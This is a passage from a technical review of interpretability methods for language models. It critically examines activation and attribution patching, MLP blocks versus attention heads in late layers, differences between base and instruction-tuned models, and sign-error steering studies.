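Patching the MLP blocks didn't support this. The largest MLP effect on the normalised logit difference was 0.131, at layer 27, compared with 0.308 for attention at layer 24. No MLP block lowered the wrong answer nearly as much as patching the residual stream did. When the clean answer was "long", the blocks in layers 27 and 28 raised the wrong answer slightly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that the suppression accumulates from many small contributions from both heads and MLP blocks.

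It was right to test the guess instead of assigning the leftover effect to MLP blocks. But log-probabilities distinguish poorly between promotion and suppression, because raising one answer's logit also lowers the other answer's probability. The table shows the effect of increasing the correct answer's logit lead by 2 when there are only two possible answers.

| Correct answer's lead | Log-probability of the correct answer | Log-probability of the wrong answer |
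|---|---|---|
| From −5 to −3 | −5.01 to −3.05 | −0.01 to −0.05 |
| From 3 to 5 | −0.05 to −0.01 | −3.05 to −5.01 |

The same change looks like promotion while the wrong answer is ahead and like suppression once the correct answer is ahead. This could explain much of the pattern. Denoising starts from a run in which the wrong answer leads, and even the strongest attention layers each restored only about a third of the difference. The wrong answer would usually still lead after such a patch, so the effect would appear as promotion. Late residual-stream patches restore nearly all of the difference, so the last part of their effect would appear as suppression.

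If so, there may be no separate suppression to explain. The refutation is also weaker than it looks, since an MLP block that lowered the wrong answer's logit by 2 would barely have changed its log-probability in this test. Comparing each answer's logit with that of an unrelated token would have been more informative. This problem doesn't affect the finding that MLP blocks have a smaller effect on the logit difference.

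The importance of late MLP blocks also varied with the task and the positions patched. In another experiment, with 71 pairs of prompts about choosing between earlier and later rewards, the MLP blocks in layers 31 and 35 were among the four most important components. In the classification task, patching all token positions instead of only the last made MLP blocks in layers 8–11 and 18 prominent.

In the reward experiment, noising the main attention layers did more damage than denoising them repaired, with a gap of 0.39 at layer 24. The AND and OR cases suggest that this result fits better with several components that are all needed than with redundancy, the interpretation Rios-Sialer and colleagues give. If other components could replace these layers, noising one of them should do little damage.

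### A final MLP block with opposite effects in different models

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) studied how models that read both images and text handle a conflict between them. When shown a blue strawberry, a model should say "blue" if asked what colour this strawberry is, and "red" if asked what colour a strawberry usually is. The team kept the image the same and patched activations at the last token between these two questions. They tested Qwen-VL (3B and 7B), LLaVA-NeXT 7B and PaliGemma (3B and 10B).

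On a second dataset with more varied conflicts, such as a snowplough clearing sand, patching the final layer's MLP block gave restored fractions of −0.10 to −0.29 in four models and +0.24 in Qwen-VL 7B.

We would expect a negative fraction from a block that always lowers the leading answer. Suppose blue leads red by 2 when the question is about the image, red leads blue by 2 when it is about strawberries in general, and the block lowers whichever answer leads by 0.4. Replacing the block's output on the image question with its output on the general question lowers red by 0.4 and stops lowering blue. Blue's lead grows to 2.8, so the restored fraction is (−2.8 + 2) / (2 + 2) = −0.2.

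However, this explanation needs more support. The second dataset provided only 17 to 33 usable examples per model, and the exception, Qwen-VL 7B, had the most. The smaller model in the same family had the opposite sign, so even closely related models may use their final MLP block differently. On the main dataset of recoloured objects, Lietzow and colleagues zeroed the MLP blocks with the most negative scores, and 11–24% of correct general-knowledge answers switched to the colour in the image in the four models that had such blocks. If a block only lowered the leading answer, removing it should have made that answer less likely to change, but zeroing may also have removed other things the blocks contribute.

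The evidence about attention heads is stronger. Zeroing a group of 8 to 24 heads flipped 68–96% of general-knowledge answers but only 0.8–7.5% of answers about the image. Zeroing groups of MLP blocks flipped 11–74% of general-knowledge answers and at most 1.4% of image answers. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that heads determine which of the two sources the model uses and MLP blocks amplify the result. This fits the results for most of the models, but in Qwen-VL 3B, zeroing MLP blocks flipped nearly as many general-knowledge answers as zeroing heads (74% against 85%).

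### Estimating patches from gradients

Patching every component separately can be very expensive. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a 1,024-token prompt gives a 70-billion-parameter model 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position to test. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that also produces gradients during training:

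estimated effect = (corrupted output − clean output) · gradient

The gradient measures how quickly the logit difference, or another chosen metric, changes for small changes in the component's output. The estimate assumes that this rate stays constant all the way to the corrupted value.

This assumption can make important components look unimportant. Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions, and one position's score is 6 higher than the other's, which gives it 99.8% of the attention. In the corrupted prompt, its score is 2 lower than the other's, and its share falls by 88 percentage points to 12%. But the gradient there gives an estimate of only 2 points, because when the share is 99.8%, small changes in the score barely affect it.

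An estimate can also miss a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If a head lowers Paris's lead by 3 directly and raises it by 2.7 through later layers, its true effect is −0.3. Overestimating the indirect effect by 10% gives 2.97, so the estimated total is only −0.03. This is a particular concern where late components erase what earlier ones wrote.

Kramár and colleagues address both problems with a method called AtP\*. It recalculates attention weights exactly before applying the gradient. It also repeats the estimate once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values so that opposing effects are less likely to cancel. They recommend using the estimates to choose candidates, then running actual activation patching on the top ones.

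Two other methods change the gradient. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) averages it over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. Relevance patching, introduced in *RelP* (2025), replaces it with a modified backward calculation. On 100 prompts from the name task, relevance patching matched real patching more closely than attribution patching did, especially for MLP outputs.

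But relevance patching can miss important effects in late layers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses a version that treats attention weights and normalisation divisors as constants, so it would attribute no effect to an entropy neuron that acts only by changing the final divisor.

The problem with AND and OR also affects gradients, and more severely. If A and B are both active and either is enough, a small change to A has no effect on the output, so its gradient is zero. Chen and colleagues found that gradient estimates miss all OR connections under noising and all AND connections under denoising, whereas methods that patch connections one after another can find some of them.

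The accuracy of the estimates depends on the model. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that they explained 27% of the variance in real patching effects and tended to be about twice as large as those effects. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of robot-control models, the correlation in one model was 0.089, not statistically distinguishable from zero. For most types of input change, the estimates there were reasonable in early layers but increasingly too small in later ones. This bias would understate the importance of the components that matter for a late-layer regularity.

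The errors in attribution patching may be concentrated in few enough components to correct. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead adds a second-order term, which accounts for how the gradient changes between the original activation and its replacement.

Checking the selected components as a group is a useful but less demanding test. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports that patching the connections ranked highest by gradient estimates did much more damage than patching the same number of random connections. This shows that the selection includes important connections, but it may also include unimportant ones and miss others that matter.

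### The same components for six different tasks

Li and Subramani tested whether circuits found in this way are specific to a task. They used base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, along with Qwen3-4B. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the name task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, easy science questions, and hard science questions.

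They estimated every component's effect on each of 1,000 prompts per task, using both EAP-IG and relevance patching, and selected the top 10% of components for each prompt. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected on at least half of its prompts. The circuits were fairly consistent across prompts. In the median case, the task circuit covered 88.6% of the components selected for an individual prompt under EAP-IG and 78.4% under relevance patching. Under EAP-IG, average coverage fell to 38.5% if the circuit included only components selected on every prompt.

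The specificity test zeroed each circuit and recorded the accuracy lost on every task. The specificity gap is the loss from removing a task's own circuit minus the average loss from removing the other five tasks' circuits. It averaged only 0.7 percentage points under EAP-IG and 5.4 under relevance patching. Replacing outputs with averages instead of zeros gave similar gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points.

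Circuits made of individual neurons showed the opposite pattern, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points but a median coverage of only about 4%. Breaking an MLP block into neurons therefore reveals differences between tasks, but few of those neurons recur from prompt to prompt.

The 0.7-point gap is partly due to how much of the network the circuits contain. Under EAP-IG, the top 10% of components on an average prompt included 20 to 24 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 MLP blocks, and at least 60% of the MLP blocks in every model. Zeroing that many blocks would probably ruin performance on almost any task, whichever task's circuit they came from. So the result shows that these circuits are not task-specific, but it doesn't show that individual MLP blocks have the same function in every task.

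The size of the circuits also makes the random controls less reliable. Li and Subramani meant to compare each circuit with a random set of other components, matched in number and type. On average, removing the EAP-IG circuit reduced accuracy more than removing the control did, by a difference of 56% of the original accuracy. But if a circuit contains 22 of 26 MLP blocks, only four remain for the control, so the comparison may exaggerate the circuit's importance.

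In each pair of tasks, removing the components unique to one task's circuit generally hurt other tasks at least as much as that task. Addition was the exception, since removing its unique components reduced its accuracy by 95% and that of the other tasks by 25%. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. If a late MLP block appears in the circuit for some regularity, a researcher should therefore check whether it also appears in circuits for unrelated behaviours.

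### How the method affects the verdict on MLP blocks

In Li and Subramani's experiments, the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of shared components by the number that appear in either circuit. Circuits found with EAP-IG for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while circuits found with EAP-IG and relevance patching for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23. If each circuit had 24 components, these overlaps would mean sharing about 17 and 9 components.

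Some of this disagreement may come from the direction of patching. Relevance patching took its gradients from the corrupted run, whereas EAP-IG averaged gradients at points between the corrupted and clean runs, so the two methods may differ in which AND and OR connections they detect.

The disagreement extends to whether heads or MLP blocks are responsible. The table shows the percentage of each circuit in Gemma 2 2B that consisted of MLP blocks.

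| Task and method | Top 1% of components | Top 10% | Top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name task, EAP-IG | 100% | 95% | 37% |
| Name task, relevance patching | 0% | 19% | 15% |
| Addition, EAP-IG | 100% | 100% | 38% |
| Addition, relevance patching | 100% | 61% | 41% |

On the name task, EAP-IG with a cut-off of 1% or 10% suggests that the circuit is mostly MLP blocks, while relevance patching suggests that it is mostly attention heads. On addition, the methods agree at 1%, so the conclusion doesn't always depend on which method is used.

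The percentages in the last column are low largely because the model has only 26 MLP blocks. The top 30% contains 71 components per prompt, so at least 45 must be heads. Under EAP-IG, the circuit was "mostly heads" even though the selection included nearly every MLP block. Reporting how many of the available blocks and heads a method selects is more informative.

Counting components also treats a head and a whole MLP block as equal units, despite their different sizes. In Gemma 2 2B, each MLP block has 9,216 neurons and about 64 million weights, while a head has about 1.8 million weights. A researcher could divide each block into 36 groups of 256 neurons, each with about as many weights as a head, but this might reverse the ranking. Suppose patching an MLP block restores 0.36 of the logit difference and patching a head restores 0.05, so the block ranks first. If the block's effect is spread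 evenly over its 36 groups, patching each group restores only 0.01, and the head ranks above all of them.

How best to divide the network depends on the question. To find out whether heads or MLP blocks account for more of a late-layer regularity, it is better to patch all the heads in the last quarter of the layers together, then all the MLP blocks there, in both directions. This avoids ranking units of different sizes, although the MLP blocks still have more weights in total. Patching smaller units afterwards can help locate where within the heads or MLP blocks the effect arises.

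## Two late-layer regularities tested for their source

Two 2026 studies each started from a late-layer regularity and tested which components produce it. One compares the layers at which instruction-tuned models and their base versions settle on a prediction. The other examines the layers in which a model writes a wrong plus or minus sign during a calculation. Both point to late MLP blocks as the source, but neither tested attention heads thoroughly enough to rule them out.

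### Instruction-tuned models settle later

Zhou (2026), in *The Convergence Gap*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models: two with 4 billion parameters (Gemma 3 and Qwen 3), three with 7 or 8 billion (Llama 3.1, Mistral and OLMo 2), and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Zhou used a lens to turn the state after each layer ℓ into a next-token distribution p_ℓ, then measured how far this was from the model's own final distribution p_L:

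convergence gap at layer ℓ = KL(p_ℓ ‖ p_L)

The gap is zero at the last layer by construction, so the finding is about how far through the layers it stays large. In all six pairs, the instruction-tuned version had the larger gap in the late layers.

One possible reason is that the two versions differ in how confident they are at the final layer. Suppose two models each split their probability 50:50 between two tokens after layer 24. If one model ends at 90:10, its gap at layer 24 is 0.51 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural). If the other ends at 70:30, its gap is only 0.09 nats, though both were equally undecided at layer 24.

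Zhou therefore compared token positions where the two versions had similar final confidence, entropy and margin between the top two tokens. The instruction-tuned versions still had a larger late gap, by 0.425 nats with the logit lens and 0.762 with the tuned lens. In two further checks that didn't use the final distribution, the instruction-tuned models' predictions changed more from one layer to the next, and their top token changed 0.203 more times on average in the remaining layers.

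The type of text matters more than these figures suggest. In four of the pairs, Zhou ran both versions on identical text. On continuations written by the instruction-tuned model, that model's late gap was 1.181 nats larger than the base model's with the usual chat template and 0.549 nats larger without it. On continuations written by the base model, the difference with the template was 0.610 nats. Matching the endpoints reduced this difference to 0.025, with an interval from −0.183 to +0.233. Zhou cautions that the matching was less successful on this text, but the result leaves open whether the delay extends to text that instruction-tuned models wouldn't write.

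The evidence so far supports the claim that these instruction-tuned models stay further from their final predictions in late layers than their base versions do, at least on the kind of text they produce. This claim isn't about any particular component.

### Exchanging MLP blocks between two versions of a model

A base model and its instruction-tuned version have the same layout, so a researcher can move a block from one to the other. Zhou did this with the MLP blocks in three windows, each covering about 40% of the layers, and kept the text the same throughout. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has layers 0–31, the early window was layers 0–12, the middle 9–21 and the late 19–31. Zhou left DeepSeek-V2-Lite out of the averages because it uses a mixture of experts.

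The table shows the average change in the gap, in nats, over the last 20% of layers. The bottom two rows come from a later check with different windows.

| MLP blocks exchanged | Instruction-tuned blocks put into the base model | Base blocks put into the instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Early window | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| Middle window | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| Late window | +0.34 | −0.51 |
| Check: a narrower window just before the late one | 0.00 | −0.38 |
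| Check: late window | +0.07 | −0.63 |

In the main experiment, the late window had the largest effect in both directions. The effect had the same sign in all five pairs but varied in size. Inserting instruction-tuned blocks raised the gap by 0.61 in Gemma and only 0.12 in Mistral.

As a control, Zhou replaced the change that the instruction-tuned blocks make to the residual stream with a random change of matched size. This raised the gap by 0.003, compared with 0.327 for the real blocks in the same experiment, so the size of the change doesn't explain the effect. But unlike a random vector, the output of almost any trained block is related to particular tokens. A more demanding control would have used late MLP blocks from a version of the model fine-tuned on something unrelated, such as computer code.

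The measure also favours late blocks, because Zhou measured the gap only over layers in the late window. Exchanging late blocks changes those readings directly, while exchanging early or middle blocks can affect them only through later layers. An exchange also changes the final distribution, and a less confident endpoint gives a smaller gap, as in the 70:30 example. Zhou matched endpoints when comparing the original models but does not report doing so for the exchanges.

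The later check, on 600 prompts, weakened half of the result. Inserting instruction-tuned late blocks into a base model now raised the gap by only 0.07, with an interval from −0.05 to +0.19. Zhou doesn't explain why the effect fell from 0.34. The reverse exchange held up, lowering the instruction-tuned model's gap by 0.63, but inserting base blocks from just before the late window also lowered it. The instruction-tuned models therefore seem to need their own late MLP blocks for part of the delay, but it is doubtful that these blocks can produce it in a base model. Zhou similarly concludes only that late MLP blocks are the strongest influence among those tested, "not a sharp layer boundary or a self-contained module".

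The qualification "among those tested" matters because Zhou exchanged only MLP blocks. Exchanging the late attention heads might have had an equal or larger effect. The results support the claim that late MLP blocks contribute to the delay, but not that they contribute more than late heads do.

Zhou also tested whether the late blocks affect what the model writes. When Zhou replaced the late-window MLP blocks of the instruction-tuned Gemma model with the base model's, its score as an assistant fell from 4.73 to 3.93, and judges preferred the unmodified model in 94.7% of comparisons. Replacing the early blocks instead gave a score of 4.75. Accuracy on multiple-choice and reasoning questions changed little, but those tests had only 60 and 40 questions. The late blocks evidently affect how the model answers, but this doesn't show that the delay does, because the replacement changed much else.

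### Late layers that depend on earlier ones

A second paper helps explain why late blocks might do so little in a base model. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) took five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and swapped everything above about 60% of the network's depth, including attention heads, between the two versions. At the first token where the versions disagreed, Zhou measured the logit of the instruction-tuned model's token minus the logit of the base model's token.

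Replacing the base model's late layers with the instruction-tuned ones raised this difference by 0.76 when the layers received the base model's earlier state, and by 2.44 when they received the instruction-tuned model's. The late layers thus had about three times as much effect when they followed the earlier computation they had been trained with. If the delay works similarly, inserting late blocks into a base model should have a weaker effect than removing them from an instruction-tuned one, as the later check in *The Convergence Gap* found. This connection is only plausible, though, because the two papers measure different things.

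A large late-layer effect does not always depend much on which model produced the earlier state. OpenMath2 is a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics. On mathematics prompts, its late layers raised the corresponding difference by 3.43 when given the base model's earlier state and by 3.28 when given its own.

To find out what affects this, Zhou fine-tuned two copies of a model to give identical answers in four formats, such as JSON or reversed text. One copy received the format request in ordinary language and the other received it as a made-up code. The late layers depended more on their own earlier state with the codes, by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B, and the difference was positive in all six training runs. Two models can therefore learn the same answers but divide the computation differently between early and late layers. Like the MLP exchanges, these experiments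 don't separate the effects of late heads from those of late MLP blocks. Separating them would require exchanging the late heads alone, the late MLP blocks alone and both together, and running each combination on each version's earlier state.

### Wrong signs that appear late

Qwen-2.5-72B calculated the determinant of a 4×4 matrix as 323 instead of 83 because it wrote a minus where a plus belonged. The rest of its arithmetic was correct. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) collected sign errors like this one from Gemma-3-27B, Mistral-Small-24B, Phi-4-14B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B. They used two tasks: calculating determinants and integrating by parts, a calculus method that requires keeping track of minus signs.

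They replayed each solution up to the token before the sign. At every layer, they used the logit lens to measure the lead of the sign the model wrote, which is its logit minus that of the opposite sign. An error counted as confirmed if the lead was at least 2 at the last layer. Depending on the model and task, the lead peaked in the last quarter of the network in 70–100% of confirmed errors.

Requiring a large lead at the last layer makes a late peak more likely. It also excluded 377 of the 1,080 determinant errors. The table compares the confirmed errors with all the errors in a second batch that Agarwal and colleagues held out for testing.

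| Model, determinant task | Late peaks among confirmed errors, both batches | Late peaks among all held-out errors |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 97% | 95% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 79% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 61% |
| Mistral-Small | 95% | 52% |

Late peaks are still the majority, but only narrowly in Mistral. For Gemma, the figure for all held-out errors uses a stricter definition of "late".

The replays also have a problem. The models originally chose the most probable token at each step, so the sign they wrote should always rank above the other sign at the last layer, but it didn't in 60 of Gemma's 126 held-out determinant errors. Either the replay differed from the original run, or the measurement sometimes used the wrong version of a sign token, such as one without its leading space.

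Models usually settle on a sign late, whether or not the sign is right. Correct signs peaked just as late as wrong ones, except in Gemma's determinants. On 48 simple subtractions, the sign peaked late every time in four of the five models.

In 28 of Qwen's confirmed determinant errors, the lead was largest before the first layer had run, but this peak was misleading. The token before the sign was usually "})", and under the lens, that token's initial vector favoured minus by almost 5 logits. The lead then collapsed and became positive for good only at about 95–99% depth. When Agarwal and colleagues checked every early peak in this way, they found that only 26 of the 703 confirmed determinant errors had settled early.

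### Fixed and amplifying layers

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated each MLP block's direct logit attribution to the sign's lead. They call a layer a "stamp" if it pushes towards minus whichever sign the model writes, and an "amplifier" if it pushes towards the sign the model writes. Both push towards minus when the model writes minus, so they differ only when it writes plus. The table gives the average contribution towards plus in the determinant task when the model writes plus.

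| Model and layer | When plus was wrong | When plus was right | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, layer 75 | −0.72 | −1.02 | Stamp |
| Gemma, layer 58 | −0.98 | +2.30 | Stamp on errors, amplifier on correct answers |
| Mistral, layer 39 | −0.14 | +0.99 | Unclear on errors, weak amplifier on correct answers |
| Phi, layer 39 | +1.56 | +2.12 | Amplifier |
| Llama, layer 79 | +2.99 | +3.38 | Amplifier |

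The sign becomes fixed at similar depths in the models, but their late layers don't all behave the same way. A layer's role can also change with the task, since Gemma's layer 58 looked like an amplifier on errors in integration by parts.

The evidence for stamps is better than the evidence for amplifiers. Suppose a layer adds 1 to the logit of plus on half of all prompts and 1 to the logit of minus on the other half, while the rest of the network gives both signs equal logits. The model will always write the sign that this layer raised, so the layer will look like an amplifier even though it determined the sign. Grouping cases by the sign the model wrote tends to make any layer that influences the sign look like an amplifier. This bias can't explain a stamp, which pushes against the sign the model wrote.

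One of Qwen's stamps predates instruction tuning. On 49 short arithmetic texts, the layer 78 MLP block of the base model pushed towards minus by 3.44 logits when minus was written and by 1.23 when plus was written. In the instruction-tuned model, the figures on the same texts were 4.82 and 1.99. Instruction tuning therefore strengthened an existing push, but nobody has tested whether this is related to the delay that Zhou measured.

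### Removing heads and MLP blocks

To test which components were necessary, Agarwal and colleagues removed individual attention heads, individual MLP blocks, and then five MLP blocks together. The table shows how much each removal changed the wrong sign's lead, averaged over held-out errors. Results marked with an asterisk come only from the first batch, which the team had used to choose the layers.

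| Model and task | Strongest single head | Strongest single MLP block | Five chosen MLP blocks | Random sets of five MLP blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, determinants | −0.03 | −1.79 | −4.25 | −0.67 |
| Llama, integration | not tested | −3.46 | −7.09 | −0.29 |
| Qwen, determinants | −0.17 | −0.46 | −2.52 | −0.42 |
| Qwen, integration | −0.12* | −0.46 | −0.98 | −0.11 |
| Gemma, determinants | −0.16 | −0.52 | −1.24 | +0.49 |
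| Gemma, integration | −0.45 | −0.63 | −0.91 | +0.03 |
| Mistral, determinants | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.32 | −0.23 |
| Mistral, integration | −0.05 | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.07 |
| Phi, determinants | −0.46* | −0.21 | −0.19 | −2.70 |
| Phi, integration | −0.23* | −0.24 | −0.04 | −0.10 |

The chosen blocks clearly matter in Llama. They also matter for Qwen's determinants, where removing five together had more than five times the effect of removing the strongest one alone. Agarwal and colleagues attribute such differences to redundancy and compensation among the blocks. Even in Llama, though, the effect of removing the chosen blocks stood out from that of the random removals in only 91 of 192 determinant errors.

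How to interpret the small effects depends on what the team removed, and they describe the MLP removals in two ways. In one description, they deleted only the part of a block's output along the "sign direction", which separates minus from plus. In the other, they replaced the whole output with its mean. The second is more likely, because deleting only the sign part from Llama's last MLP block in a separate experiment lowered the lead by 0.86, whereas the removal in question lowered it by 1.79.

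If they did use the mean, the test was poorly suited to finding stamps, because mean ablation preserves a push that is the same on every prompt. This matters especially for Phi, where 88% of the errors are unwanted minuses. Agarwal and colleagues replaced the outputs of 15 Phi layers at once with their means, and the lead fell by only 1.34 from a median of 17.8. They conclude that Phi writes the sign redundantly across many layers. But the lead would also fall little if those layers pushed towards minus by similar amounts on most of the prompts, because the mean would preserve that push. Zero ablation, or deleting the sign part from all 15 layers, would distinguish these explanations.

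Removing the five blocks had little average effect in Mistral because larger changes on individual errors mostly cancelled out. On the 66 held-out determinant errors with an initial lead of at least 2, the removal lowered the lead by an average of 2.73. For the overall average to be −0.32, the lead must have risen by an average of about 1.8 on the other 76 errors. Replacing the blocks' outputs with their means would produce this pattern if the blocks helped to determine which sign wins in each case. The removal also reversed 11 signs, compared with an average of 4 for random sets.

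### Do the results rule out attention?

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that "attention is not the carrier", on the grounds that no single head changed the lead by more than 0.46 logits. But in their supplementary results for the first batch of integration errors, removing one Gemma head lowered the lead by 1.01 and removing another raised it by 1.36.

The researchers tested only 5 to 12 heads per model, while Llama-3.3-70B has 5,120. They chose the candidates mainly by direct logit attribution within the last 13 layers, so they could easily have missed heads that act through later MLP blocks. In Gemma, the candidate heads' direct contributions were close to zero, which made the ranking almost arbitrary. Yet two of those heads had the largest effects of any heads they tested.

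A more basic problem is that removing heads one at a time can miss redundant heads. Removing MLP blocks one at a time missed much of the effect in Qwen, where the strongest block changed the lead by only 0.46 but five blocks together changed it by 2.52. Agarwal and colleagues didn't remove heads jointly in Phi, Llama or Qwen, reasoning that there were no individual effects to add up, but redundant heads can have a joint effect without individual ones. They did remove all the heads in one Qwen layer, which corrected none of 147 errors, though heads in other layers could have compensated.

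They removed heads together in Gemma, and in Mistral on determinants. The table compares the effects of removing all the candidate Gemma heads that seemed to favour the wrong sign and of removing the five MLP blocks.

| Gemma errors | Heads together | Five MLP blocks together |
|---|---|---|
| Determinants, first batch | −0.64 | −3.62 |
| Determinants, held-out | −0.16 | −1.24 |
| Integration, first batch | −1.64 | −2.86 |
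| Integration, held-out | −0.80 | −0.91 |

In the determinant task, the MLP blocks had a much larger effect than these heads. In held-out integration errors, the two effects were nearly equal, although a few heads are a far smaller part of the network than five MLP blocks. Agarwal and colleagues prefer to compare −0.80 with −1.73, the MLP effect on errors with a lead of at least 2, but the −0.80 covers all the errors, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

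Attention may also matter in Phi. Subtracting the sign direction from two of its MLP blocks and zeroing some late attention outputs together lowered the lead on determinants by 6.70. At three times the dose, the subtraction alone lowered the lead by about 8. If the effect is proportional to the dose, the subtraction contributed roughly 2.7 of the 6.70, and zeroing the attention outputs contributed the other 4. The team found diminishing effects at even higher doses. If these had already begun at the tripled dose, attention's share would be smaller.

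The sign study therefore gives good evidence that particular late MLP blocks contribute to the sign in Llama and, on determinants, in Qwen and Gemma. It doesn't establish that attention heads contribute little. To test that, the researchers could remove all the late heads together, using the same replacement values as for the MLP blocks.

### Steering the sign

Agarwal and colleagues also tried to correct the errors by changing the output h of the MLP blocks in two late layers:

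new output = h − α(h · d)d

Here d is the sign direction, scaled to length 1. It is the unembedding column for minus, with the column for plus subtracted from it, adjusted for the final normalisation's learned scaling. A dose α of 1 removes the block's output along this direction, and a dose of 3 reverses that output and doubles its size. The table shows the results at a dose of 3, with both batches combined.

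| Model | Wrong minuses flipped: determinants, integration | Correct minuses broken: determinants, integration |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 39%, 54% | 59%, 37% |
| Mistral | 34%, 76% | 63%, 75% |
| Phi | 3%, 4% | 1%, 0% |
| Llama | 35%, 81% | 95%, 100% |
| Qwen | 28%, 37% | 42%, 0% |

On held-out errors, the proportion of wrong minuses that the intervention flipped ranged from 4% to 93%, though the 93% represents 13 of 14 cases. In Llama, the intervention broke nearly every correct minus and none of the correct pluses, so it removes minuses whether or not they are wrong. In Mistral, it also broke most correct pluses, so its effect there wasn't specific to minuses.

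A random direction of matched size flipped only 1 of 923 wrong minuses, which rules out general disruption. But this control is easy to pass. The sign direction comes from the unembedding matrix, so changing a block's output along it changes the lead almost by definition. A random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the sign direction, so it barely affects the lead. A direction separating two other common tokens would have been a harder test.

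When the team replaced the output of Llama's last MLP block with its average output from correct solutions, the change corrected 27 of 189 errors. But correct and incorrect solutions contained different proportions of minus signs. When the team took the averages from solutions with the same written sign, the replacement corrected only 8 errors, and the wrong sign's lead grew on average. Most of the apparent repair had therefore come from the mix of signs, not from anything specific to correct solutions.

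Agarwal and colleagues preregistered their main tests, fixing six predictions per model and the thresholds for passing before they analysed the held-out data. Of the 29 predictions they scored, 23 passed. Four of the six that didn't pass were for Gemma, partly because the layers chosen from the first batch weren't the strongest in the second. The 23 include a Llama steering test that they label exploratory and a Phi prediction for which one of the two tasks narrowly missed its threshold. They counted a similar Mistral result as a near miss rather than a pass.

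Preregistration makes it less likely that the team picked favourable results afterwards, and the correct prediction that Phi would be hard to steer is the most impressive part of the record. But none of the six predictions concerned attention heads, so the score doesn't support the claim about attention.

### Finding a location and changing a behaviour

Phi had the highest proportion of late peaks of the five models in both tasks, tied with Qwen on integration, but it was the hardest to steer. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that knowing where a model writes a sign doesn't reveal whether an intervention there can change it. This is correct, but the reason seems fairly simple. Phi's wrong signs started with much larger leads. On determinants, steering lowered the wrong sign's lead by an average of 8.8 logits in Phi, compared with 4.5 in Llama, but a reduction of 8.8 reverses a lead of 5 and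 not a lead of 18. At a dose of 12, changing a single Phi layer flipped 12 of 57 determinant errors.

A researcher could have predicted much of this resistance from the size of the lead, which is visible in the unmodified output, and a rough estimate of the push. The team nevertheless describes the resistance as measurable only by intervening. Llama, their clearest amplifier, was also one of the easiest models to steer, which counts against their suggestion that amplifiers resist steering and stamps do not.

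Work on editing facts had already shown a gap between locating a behaviour and changing it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They located each fact by adding noise to its subject, such as "Paris", and then restoring the original MLP outputs a few layers at a time to see which layers brought back the correct answer. They also edited the weights of one MLP block at a time to make the model give a false answer.

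Hase and colleagues found that how well a layer restored the answer barely predicted how well edits to that layer worked. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation between restoration and editing success was −0.13. Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the restoration results raised this to 94.8%. Edits succeeded almost everywhere except in the last layer, so there was little variation left to explain, but the results were much the same with other editing methods and measures of success. The relationship was strongest when they changed the editing task to resemble the restoration test, and even then restoration explained only an additional 3%.

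They conclude that restoring activations shows which layers carry a fact in an ordinary run, while editing shows where changing the weights can override it, which may be in a layer that doesn't normally carry it. The sign study extends this distinction from weight edits to changes in activations.

Successfully changing a behaviour at some location is weak evidence that the behaviour normally arises there. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this with Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned version of Llama, on questions that people often answer with misconceptions. They used probes to find the 16 of its 1,024 attention heads that best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a standard steering vector to these heads made the model's answers more truthful. Doing the same to random sets of 16 heads was much less effective.

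That matched random control is less convincing than it looks, because the probes and the steering vectors relied on the same activations. A head with a poor probe therefore also tended to get a poor vector. To address this, Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible intervention for each set of heads. Random heads then did about as well as the selected ones, and both came close to the result of fine-tuning all the heads' output weights. Of 24 heads they tested individually, 5 worked just as well, and none of those 5 had a high probe accuracy. A random control can make a location look special simply because the intervention suits that location better.

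For someone who wants to change a behaviour, a small trial intervention may be more useful than a precise location. In *Predictive Memory Localization*, Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried to predict when a steering direction would change the answer to one question without damaging answers to others. Measuring how well the direction separated the two answers in unmodified runs helped little. The best predictor of the model's response to steering was its response to the same steering at 1/2.5 or 1/5 of the strength. Given one case where an outcome such as a change or damage occurred and one where it didn't, forecasts that included this weak-steering response ranked the first case higher about 80–83% of the time in three models. The experiments used layers near the middle of small models. The response to weak steering unsurprisingly predicts the response to stronger steering, but it doesn't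 show which components produce the answer in an ordinary run.

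## Whether the same components are responsible in different models

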